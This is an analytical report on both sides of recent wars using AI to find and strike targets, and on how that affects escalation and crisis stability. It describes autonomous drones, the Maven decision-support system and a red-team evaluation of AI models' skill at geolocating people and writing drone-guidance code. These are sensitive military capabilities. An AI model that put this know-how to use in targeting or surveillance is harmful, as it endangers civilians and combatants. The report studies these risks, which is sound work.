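# AI targeting by both sides in a conflict, and its effects on escalation and crisis stability

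## What crisis stability is and what AI does in targeting

Targeting is choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Armed forces increasingly give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to programs that have learned from large sets of examples to recognise a vehicle, a radar or a radio signal. *AI target identification* is the use of software to detect, classify or rank possible targets from images, signals or other data. *Two-sided AI targeting* means that both opponents in a crisis or war use such software, though not necessarily equally well. Strategists disagree about how it affects *escalation*, the growth of a conflict past limits that its participants care about, and *crisis stability*, the condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

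### The targeting cycle

A *targeting cycle* is the series of steps from noticing something to learning whether a strike on it worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call the sequence the kill chain. The first four names date to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and "target anything that moves" anywhere on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

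Air Force planners normally start work on a day's strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. The six steps are for targets that turn up too late to be included in that plan. For example, a drone might be circling over a valley when a truck carrying a missile launcher pulls out of a barn.

To *find* the launcher without software, an analyst watches video, most of which shows nothing. A detection program checks every frame and marks each object that resembles the launchers in its training images, often with a confidence score. Staff choose the score at which the program raises an alert. If they set it low, the program flags many tractors, and if they set it high, it misses launchers. The Air Force tells commanders not to send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect. Detection software probably weakens that rule, since no analyst has to watch all the extra footage.

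*Fixing* the target means identifying it and locating it precisely enough to hit. Staff point other sensors at the truck, and software can compare the drone's picture with a radar image or an intercepted radio signal to assess how well they agree. The Air Force wants to know whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what it is about to do. Image recognition is good at identifying types, less good at telling allegiance when both armies drive similar trucks, and poor at judging intent. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that predictive systems may do well where physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a missile will land, but fail when they have to infer intentions from actions. They also list brittleness among the technology's flaws. For example,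 a program trained on summer pictures may miss the same truck in snow.

The drone's operators then have to *track* the truck. If it drives under trees and they lose it, they may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Software can match the truck that comes out on the far side with the one that went in, or send a second drone to the likely exit. Operators can also follow the track backwards through recorded video to where the truck came from, which may be a depot with more launchers. American forces did this in Iraq and Afghanistan, and software that searches stored footage makes it much less work.

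In the step the Air Force calls *target*, staff choose a weapon and the effect they want. They check the launcher against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, and get approval. This can be the longest of the six steps. AI can rank the launcher against other targets, list the aircraft and missiles within reach, and draft strike options with a damage estimate for each.

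*Engaging* means confirming that the truck is hostile and getting the order to whoever operates the weapon. AI may play no part in this, or it may steer the missile over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. Staff then *assess* the strike by comparing pictures from before and after, and decide whether to attack again. A program can make that comparison in seconds, but it can also count a burnt decoy as a destroyed launcher.

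The steps can overlap. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix a launcher almost at once, and staff can run the legal and damage checks while others are still tracking. How much time AI saves depends on which steps take the most time. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the site. The strike did not kill Saddam, and American soldiers captured him that December. Targeting software can shorten the 48 minutes before the bomber changed course, but not the 12 minutes after. It can shorten the wait for approval only as far as the people who approve strikes allow.

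### Recommending a strike and carrying one out

A *decision-support system* is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. SIPRI sorts these systems by function. Descriptive systems organise and present data, such as a map with a missile launcher marked on it. Predictive systems estimate what may happen next, such as which road the launcher might take. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, such as striking the launcher immediately with a particular missile. Chernavskikh and Palayer think even descriptive systems can influence a decision, because the way they present information may lead an officer to an escalatory conclusion that no system recommended.

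*Autonomous engagement* means that a weapon selects and strikes a target with no human decision on that target. The main American text on the subject, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. If an officer picks out a truck on a screen and the missile steers itself there, the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If the officer sends a weapon to circle a valley and attack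 any launcher its software recognises, the engagement is autonomous, even though a person launched the weapon and chose the valley.

The line is harder to draw for groups of targets. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that strike "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that nobody outside the department knows exactly how it interprets the phrase. Judging by an automatic transcript from the United Nations, diplomats negotiating over such weapons have tried to be more exact. They consider the choice human when people have identified a particular formation themselves, but not when the system chooses targets from a class of objects.

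Governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from a UN group of government experts, contains a provisional definition close to the American one. A November 2026 conference in Geneva ended with a promise of more talks but did not settle whether any future rules would be binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The American definition may also change, because a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

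In practice, an AI system that only recommends targets can come close to deciding them, because a person may approve whatever appears on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. SIPRI notes that it can affect even people who fully understand the system's logic, because they lack the time to check or the data are too complex to go through.

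### Three ways a conflict grows

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may therefore disagree about where the threshold lies.

*Deliberate escalation* is intentional escalation. In 1917, for example, Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy and accepting the risk that angry neutral states would join its enemies.

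*Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn. In 1950 United Nations forces under American command pushed back a North Korean invasion and advanced into the north. Officials in Washington considered whether China would intervene and decided it would not. Beijing had tried to signal its intention, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops entered the war late that year, and the fighting went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the line was the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. More recent work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south, which would mean that even historians with decades to study the question had put the line in the wrong place.

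*Accidental escalation* follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Morgan and colleagues separate deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because leaders don't know they are choosing to escalate. It is more useful to tell them beforehand which acts would cross the line. Preventing accidents requires training, discipline and clear orders. The remedies can also conflict. Forces that stand ready to deter are more likely to have accidents, and an effort to reassure an opponent may look like reluctance to fight.

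A strike on the launcher in the valley could be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation, depending on what the attacker knew. The launcher may be a *dual-capable system*, meaning a weapon, launcher or sensor that serves both conventional and nuclear missions. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander, which fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. Dual-capable systems are one source of *entanglement*, the overlap of nuclear and conventional forces or command systems, which means that an attack on one may also hit the other. If a general knows this and strikes the launcher to make the enemy feel threatened, the escalation is deliberate. If the general thinks the launcher is conventional but the enemy counts it among its nuclear forces, the escalation is inadvertent. Detection software does not help here, because a picture of the launcher does not show the warhead.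 If the software mistakes an ambulance for the launcher, the strike is an accident.

RAND also describes a mixed case, in which a false report of an attack leads leaders to escalate on purpose. A program that misreads sensor data could produce such a report.

### Crisis stability and the fear of waiting

Crisis stability concerns the decision whether to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the wider term "strategic stability" for a situation in which two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to launch a pre-emptive strike, even during a crisis. War can still start, but only if one side concludes that nothing else will protect its core interests. In an unstable crisis, two governments that both prefer peace can end up at war because each fears what will happen if it waits.

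The *first-strike incentive* is how much better off a side expects to be if it strikes first than if the enemy does. Between nuclear powers, a *second-strike force* is mainly what keeps this incentive low. It consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and remain available for retaliation, typically those on patrolling submarines and road-mobile launchers. A country with twenty launchers scattered through forests can wait out an alarm that may prove false. If its leaders come to believe that enemy drones have located eighteen of them, waiting looks much riskier, even if they are wrong. Morgan and colleagues at RAND describe "use-or-lose" pressures on new nuclear states, which at first have no force that could survive an attack.

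Horowitz notes that crisis stability applies in principle beyond nuclear weapons. Two countries without them can have the same incentive to strike first if each keeps its aircraft in the open, within range of the other's missiles.

### What counts as both sides

The term *two-sided AI targeting* includes conflicts where one side's software is better than the other's, as is usually the case. Suppose one army has satellites, long-range drones and programs trained on millions of images, while the other flies cheap drones with a commercial detector. The stronger army still has to hide and move its launchers, because the cheap drones will find some of them. The weaker army has to guess how much the stronger one can see. The term applies because each army plans around the other's system, which would not happen if only one had AI targeting.

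Each side responds to its estimate of the other's system, so an overrated system can frighten an opponent as much as a good one. These estimates can be too high or too low. Horowitz describes early periods in which people overestimate how well a technology works, and later ones in which they underestimate it.

A further problem, *correlated errors*, arises only when both sides use such software. These are errors that two systems make together more often than chance would produce. If each side's program mistakes one aid convoy in a hundred for a column of enemy vehicles, and the errors are independent, both programs will misread about one convoy in ten thousand. If the programs learned from similar pictures, they may misread the same convoys, and the figure could rise to nearly one in a hundred. To each side, the other would then appear to be moving up troops on the same road at the same time.

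Some analysts think that when both sides use fast AI targeting systems, the speed pushes each toward striking first. Others think the effect is small, or even steadying. A third view is that the effect depends entirely on whether AI lets one side find the other's nuclear forces. Horowitz holds a version of this view, in which the risks governments take with AI depend on how confident they are in their second-strike forces, but also says that the evidence to test such claims in the nuclear domain does not yet exist. Analysts also disagree about whether faster targeting gives leaders less time or more, whether the two sides' programs make correlated errors, and whether a government watching the other side's automated systems can tell if they are following orders or malfunctioning.

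## Wars in which both sides have used AI to find targets

AI software for finding targets played a part in at least four wars between 2022 and 2026. Russia's war against Ukraine is the only one with good evidence that both armies used it themselves. In the 2026 war over Iran, the United States had a powerful system of its own, while Iran probably relied on images that foreigners had collected and perhaps analysed with AI. An Indian officer has described using such software against Pakistan in May 2025, but Pakistan has said much less. In Gaza, only Israel appears to have had it.

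Nearly all the evidence that both sides in a war have used AI to find targets comes from sources with a stake in what people believe. Defence ministries praise their own software, intelligence services describe the enemy's, and companies have products to sell. Wreckage is harder to fake, but it contains only what was aboard the weapon, so it cannot reveal software that runs in a headquarters.

### Russia and Ukraine

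Ukrainian forces share a digital map of the battlefield called DELTA. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, says that in such systems a drone detects something, software places it on the live map, and the nearest artillery unit gets an alert (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

AI helps most with detecting targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that a platform called Avengers Labs detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in DELTA's video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, so the 70 per cent figure is hard to judge. The data behind the platform may matter more than its detection rate. Avengers Labs holds five million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. More than 100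 Ukrainian companies have access to the Brave1 Dataroom, a government collection focused on aerial targets.

The best-documented use of AI is at the end of the targeting cycle, in the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot flies by video link, picks a vehicle on the screen and locks on, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Jamming near the target then matters much less, because the drone no longer needs the link. Recognition software aboard the drone lets it lock on from up to 2 kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Pentagon would class these drones as semi-autonomous. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it doesn't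 give the starting number.

The trials the ministry was announcing went further. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed, LB.ua (2026) reported. Ukraine has also automated much of its defence against the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *Next-generation interceptors* that a person selects the Shahed and gives the order, and an interceptor drone then does nearly everything else. The ministry says the system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

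Software that plans whole operations is less advanced. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine already has AI tools in its command systems, some from foreign companies such as the American firm Palantir. He wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from the front-line unit to the strategic command. Tsvok predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, if the fighting goes on that long (Hunder 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

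Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has confirmed that the country tested drones that choose their own targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024 to destroy whatever they found in a given area. This is one industry figure's account, given two years after the event.

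On the Russian side, the first much-discussed case was the V2U, a small drone that loiters over an area until it finds something to hit. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. The Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists the parts Ukrainians found inside, including a Chinese circuit board with a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American firm Nvidia. Russia reportedly sends V2Us out in groups of two to about six. The parts are good evidence that the drone could run recognition software, but TechRadar noted that no other source had confirmed Ukrainian intelligence's claim about what the software does. The same month a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described a Shahed-type drone with the same Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, a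 claim that also comes only from the Ukrainian side.

The evidence became much stronger in the summer of 2026. On 6 July a small Russian Molniya drone crashed beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage but no antenna, which meant that no pilot could have been flying it by radio. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and officials said it held pictures of the terrain along the route and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks. They concluded that people had chosen the petrol station and the drone had chosen what to hit there. Kramer reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials showed the paper's journalists debris from two such drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs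 that the part was a Jetson Orin. The account of the code still rests on the Ukrainians' word, but it fits the missing antenna. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Russia tested its counterpart to DELTA, the Svod Tactical Situational Awareness Complex, in late 2025 and has been issuing it to front-line units since. Both governments maintain that these systems offer a commander options and leave the choice to a person. Miron told Al Jazeera that it was impossible to find out how far this was true. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, but he was describing an enemy's planning from the outside.

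The two armies therefore look close to equal in what their drones can do. Ukraine appears to be ahead in software for finding and sharing targets, though part of that lead may not be real. Ukraine publishes its figures to attract investors and allies, whereas much of what outsiders know about Russian AI comes from Ukrainians examining crashed drones. Both sides have moved fast. In June 2025 Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, titled her survey *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025). In September 2026 McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, agreed that a fully autonomous battlefield had not arrived, but thought that one with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years.

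President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a shorter deadline when he told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that there was a real probability that AI, and not only people, would be making decisions on the battlefield as early as the next year. He said Ukraine needed peace before then and asked other leaders to deliberately slow weapons development, RBC-Ukraine reported in *Зеленський*. Judging by the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, drones were already making some of those decisions, so he probably meant that they would do so routinely. He was also making a case for ending the war. Ukrainian arms makers interviewed for RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* said the trend was already under way, but that most combat systems still left the decision to fire to a commander or operator. The same article cites a Washington Post report that in late September American and Russian diplomats got a provision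 on human control of lethal weapons removed from a UN draft.

### The United States, Israel and Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. The original project handled only the *find* step of the targeting cycle, but the present version covers most of the cycle, going by the description in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

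Suppose an Iranian air defence crew switches on its radar. In the *find* and *fix* steps, Maven combines the radar signal with satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications on one map. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. When an officer selects the radar on the screen, the software lists options for striking it. In this *target* step, it works out which friendly unit is best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. The officer can pass the order on from the same screen. After the strike, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

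Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024 and helps rank targets. Commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, ranked by strategic importance. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work, because the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and others.

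Maven's use in the war is about as well documented as a current military system's can be. Senior American officials have acknowledged it, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in a video briefing that AI tools sift large amounts of data in seconds. Much of the detail comes from a talk at Palantir's own conference by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called the system "revolutionary". The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. None of these statements includes the share of targets that Maven proposed or how often officers rejected its proposals. Officers are supposed to review every target, but this did not prevent the strike on a school in Minab, which officials have blamed on human error.

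Iran had nothing comparable that anyone has documented. It has one high-resolution imaging satellite, Khayyam, which Russia built and launched in 2022. The satellite can distinguish objects about 0.7 metres across, which is enough to count aircraft on a runway. But a single satellite passes over a given base only occasionally, and the war destroyed Iran's ground receiving stations. Iran needed help from abroad to get images regularly.

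Some help was available to anyone online. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, collects satellite images, aircraft transponder signals and ship-tracking data, and uses AI to tag what it recognises in them, including the type, number and position of aircraft and missile defence systems. As the war approached, the company's images circulated on Chinese and Western social media, showing two American carrier groups on their way to the region and aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* says that MizarVision is not part of the Chinese military but holds a certificate that the military's suppliers need.

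MizarVision has also tried to work out where bombers fly. Bombers rarely broadcast their position on a mission, but the tankers that refuel them often do. The company tracked the tankers, compared their movements with known strikes and tried to infer the bombers' routes. Wang writes in *How a Chinese company said it used AI*, a South China Morning Post article, that it was unclear what AI contributed. An analyst might have done the same work with a spreadsheet. Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it said was a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it.

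It is harder to establish whether any of this reached Iranian missile crews. The American government sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, Earth Eye and Chang Guang Satellite Technology. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that the government accused Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request and Earth Eye of providing Iran with images. The government described MizarVision as having published American military activity. Iran could have used published images, but publication is weaker evidence that it did so than a delivery would be. In April, American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether adversaries were making serious use of such tools. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the firms were advertising to make up for Chinese intelligence's embarrassment at not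 foreseeing the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Iran's missiles and drones damaged valuable equipment, including radars belonging to the THAAD missile defence system, satellite terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, and an E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. According to an article in The Space Review, it is highly likely that Iran used foreign images to aim and that Russia supplied some of them. The Washington Post had already reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. Finding a large air base that has been on maps for decades doesn't require AI. Hitting a particular aircraft on the tarmac does require a recent image, but a human analyst could have read it. There is good evidence that Iran had foreign help finding targets, but little evidence that AI made the difference.

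The Americans acted as though adversaries were sharing intelligence with Iran. When reporters asked about it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around". In that sense the war was two-sided even if Iran never ran its own detection program, because American commanders had to plan as if someone was watching and passing on the results.

### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan in what it called Operation Sindoor, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days. An Indian military officer later said that India had used an AI system for targeting with "an accuracy rate of 94 percent". The system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani army units, including their radio emissions, equipment locations and usual movements. The account is in South Asian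 Voices, an online journal connected with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

The officer's figure of 94 per cent could mean that 94 of every 100 targets the system proposed were real. It could also mean that the system correctly labelled 94 per cent of all the objects it examined, which would be far worse. If it examined 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 were military launchers, and was 94 per cent accurate on both kinds, it would find 94 launchers but also flag 594 harmless vehicles, so about six of every seven alerts would be false. The official claim doesn't define the figure, so it is unclear which meaning the officer intended, and Pakistan is unlikely to confirm it.

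Pakistan has said little about its own software. Its air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2022, and official statements described the air force's Gold Eagle exercise in February 2026 as centred on AI-enabled operations. That exercise took place nine months after the fighting, so it is not evidence of what Pakistan used during it. India adopted an "AI roadmap" after the conflict, which suggests that its armed forces thought they had a lot left to do.

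### How evenly matched the sides were

Gaza is the clearest one-sided case. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as databases that help analysts. Hamas could hide from Israeli sensors but had no known equivalent system, so Israeli commanders had no reason to fear that deciding slowly would let an enemy algorithm find their forces first. Gaza is therefore useful for studying how people use machine recommendations, but it is poor evidence of what happens when both sides have such systems.

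| War | Side | What it used | Steps of the targeting cycle | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 onwards | Ukraine | DELTA, Avengers Labs, last-stage drone guidance | Find to assess | Strong for use; performance figures are official claims |
| | Russia | V2U and Molniya drones, Svod | Find, fix and engage | Strong for onboard computers, from wreckage; weak for headquarters software |
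| Iran, 2026 | United States | Maven Smart System with a language model | Find, fix, target and assess | Strong; officials have acknowledged it |
| | Iran | Foreign satellite images, some perhaps tagged by AI | Find and fix | Moderate for the images, weak for the AI |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India | Unnamed targeting system | Find and fix | One officer's claim |
| | Pakistan | Unknown | Unknown | Almost none |
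| Gaza, from 2023 | Israel | Lavender | Find | Press reports, which Israel disputes |
| | Hamas | None known | None | Not applicable |

These cases provide limited evidence about crisis stability. India and Pakistan are the only opponents that both have nuclear weapons, and the evidence that both sides used AI to find targets is thinnest there. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, although Ukrainian drones struck Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Where the evidence for AI use on both sides is best, the armies had already been fighting a full-scale war for years by the time the software mattered, so we can learn something from it about how a war changes but very little about how one starts.

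### How the weaker side catches up

A targeting system needs images, people to interpret them and a way to guide a weapon to what they find. All of these used to be expensive, but commercial satellites have made the images much cheaper. A government without a satellite fleet can buy images or get them from a friendly state, and software can count the aircraft at dozens of bases every morning, a job that once took a roomful of analysts.

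Purchased satellite images may be hours or days old, so they are more useful against a radar station than against a launcher that moves every night. The seller can also cut off the supply. Vantor, an American satellite company, says that it sells nothing to Chinese entities and limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. Planet Labs, another American company, said that MizarVision's wartime images did not come from its satellites. Such restrictions have less effect once China's own satellites can supply the images. Ryan Fedasiuk, who follows these firms at the American Enterprise Institute, believes that MizarVision buys much of its imagery from the Chinese Jilin constellation.

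General-purpose AI models may now be doing the same for the analysts. In September 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could misuse AI models, tested several models on the *find* and *fix* steps and on software for drones. Its paper, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026), compared versions of Claude with Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and then use without the developer's permission or knowledge.

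To test *find*, the researchers invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata and generated social media posts for their members. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth investigating. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, linked accounts about as well as the best Claude model in the easy and medium cases, but did worse than Claude when people hid their tracks better. A typical case was about 37,000 words long, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview assessed it in about 11 minutes.

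For *fix*, the models had to guess where photographs were taken using only the images. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and it placed 24 per cent within one kilometre. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, but it still placed 17 per cent within one kilometre. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because they play with different pictures and can look around the scene. In another test, the models estimated the home locations of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a week of their posts. The median error was 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview, 26 for Kimi K3 and 31 for GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 kilometres.

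A location estimate that is off by 20 kilometres is useless for aiming a missile, but it can help someone decide where to point a drone. The larger problem is that the tests were about people in cities. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not closely imitate locating something in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield, as an army hunting for launchers must. They are better evidence that a weaker state could cheaply track an opponent's officers, or find a unit through its soldiers' posts.

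The gap between models was much wider on the drone tests. In a simulator, each model had to write software that would fly a small drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away, using only a forward camera, motion sensors and a barometer. The vehicle was marked in the first frame, as when a pilot locks on. The model got 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each one. Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 per cent of launches, and Kimi K3 hit it on 15 per cent. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit on 20 per cent of launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6 per cent. No model could consistently hit camouflaged or evading vehicles.

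Kimi K3 did better at dropping a simulated payload. On 83 per cent of its flights against a stationary target, the typical drop landed within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Against a slowly moving target, the figure was 53 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for Opus 5. But when the simulator jammed or falsified the satellite navigation signal, Kimi K3's drones ended up more than 100 metres from their destination, a serious handicap in Ukraine, where jamming is routine. Opus 5 did somewhat better when the signal was lost rather than falsified, but it also failed in the hardest setting.

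These results probably understate what a determined user could do. The models worked without the internet or a human engineer and had to build tracking software from scratch, which an army doesn't have to do. Some fielded drones carry a dedicated module that keeps the drone locked on its target, and a Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers do. General-purpose models may therefore help a weaker side most with analysis, while guidance comes from cheap hardware and from years of combat footage that Russia and Ukraine have and most countries lack.

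Developers can restrict the models they host. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added filters that block weapons work after finding that people, including Russian operators, were misusing Claude for it. Nobody can add a filter to a copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on someone else's computer. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since it sells closed models and campaigns for limits on China's access to chips. By its own scores, the open-weight models are well behind on the harder tasks, and it also says that material constraints still hold groups back. A group that uses a model to find an air base in seconds still needs missiles to hit it.

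## The view that two fast targeting systems make escalation more likely

Analysts who think AI targeting on both sides makes a crisis more dangerous give two main reasons. Leaders may strike early because they fear being struck, and automated systems may start shooting at each other before any leader has made a decision. The first argument is much older. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out its logic in the 1950s, before computers could identify objects in photographs.

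### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling set out the argument in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot, and either suspicion is a reason to shoot first.

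Governments in a crisis can face the same problem. Suppose a side loses *a* if it strikes first, whatever the enemy does, mainly because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. If it waits, it loses nothing if the enemy also waits, and *b* if the enemy strikes. If the side puts the chance of an enemy strike at *p*, its average loss from waiting is *p* × *b*, so striking is the better choice when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*. Schelling gives a more general rule in a footnote, which weighs the loss from attacking when there was no need against the loss from failing to attack when there was. It reduces to *a*/*b* if the loss from striking is the same whether or not the enemy was going to strike.

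Suppose *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, in units of damage. The threshold is then 0.6. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of attack will wait, because it expects to lose 40 by waiting and 60 by striking. If both sides then acquire AI target identification, each can find more of the other's launchers and aircraft. A first strike destroys more of them and weakens retaliation, so *a* falls to 30. Being struck is worse for the same reason, so *b* rises to 120. The threshold drops to 0.25. With the same 40 per cent estimate, the government now expects to lose 48 by waiting and 30 by striking, although the enemy has become no more hostile.

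The change has two sources. In this simple version a side's own software lowers *a*, and its opponent's software raises *b*.

| Who has AI targeting | *a* | *b* | Threshold (*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only this side | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Only the opponent | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Both sides | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, the first system causes most of the fall in its owner's threshold, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3. A second system, on the other side, lowers that threshold only to 0.25, but it also halves its own owner's threshold, from 0.5 to 0.25, leaving two governments that are easy to frighten instead of one.

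The numbers are invented, but analysts have reasons to expect *a* to fall. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) discuss swarms of small autonomous drones, which are cheap, put no pilots at risk and can attack from many directions at once. They think these three traits together give each side a strong incentive to attack first, even if any one alone might not matter much. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue more broadly that emerging technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, and so create incentives for pre-emption.

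Each government can also make the same calculation for its opponent. Suppose neither knows how worried the other is, and each thinks the other's estimate of the danger could be anything from 0 to 0.5, with equal probability. When both thresholds were 0.6, no estimate in that range would have made the opponent strike. With both at 0.25, half the range lies above the threshold. Although neither government wanted a war, each must now expect a 50 per cent chance that the other will strike out of fear alone, twice the 25 per cent that would justify its own strike.

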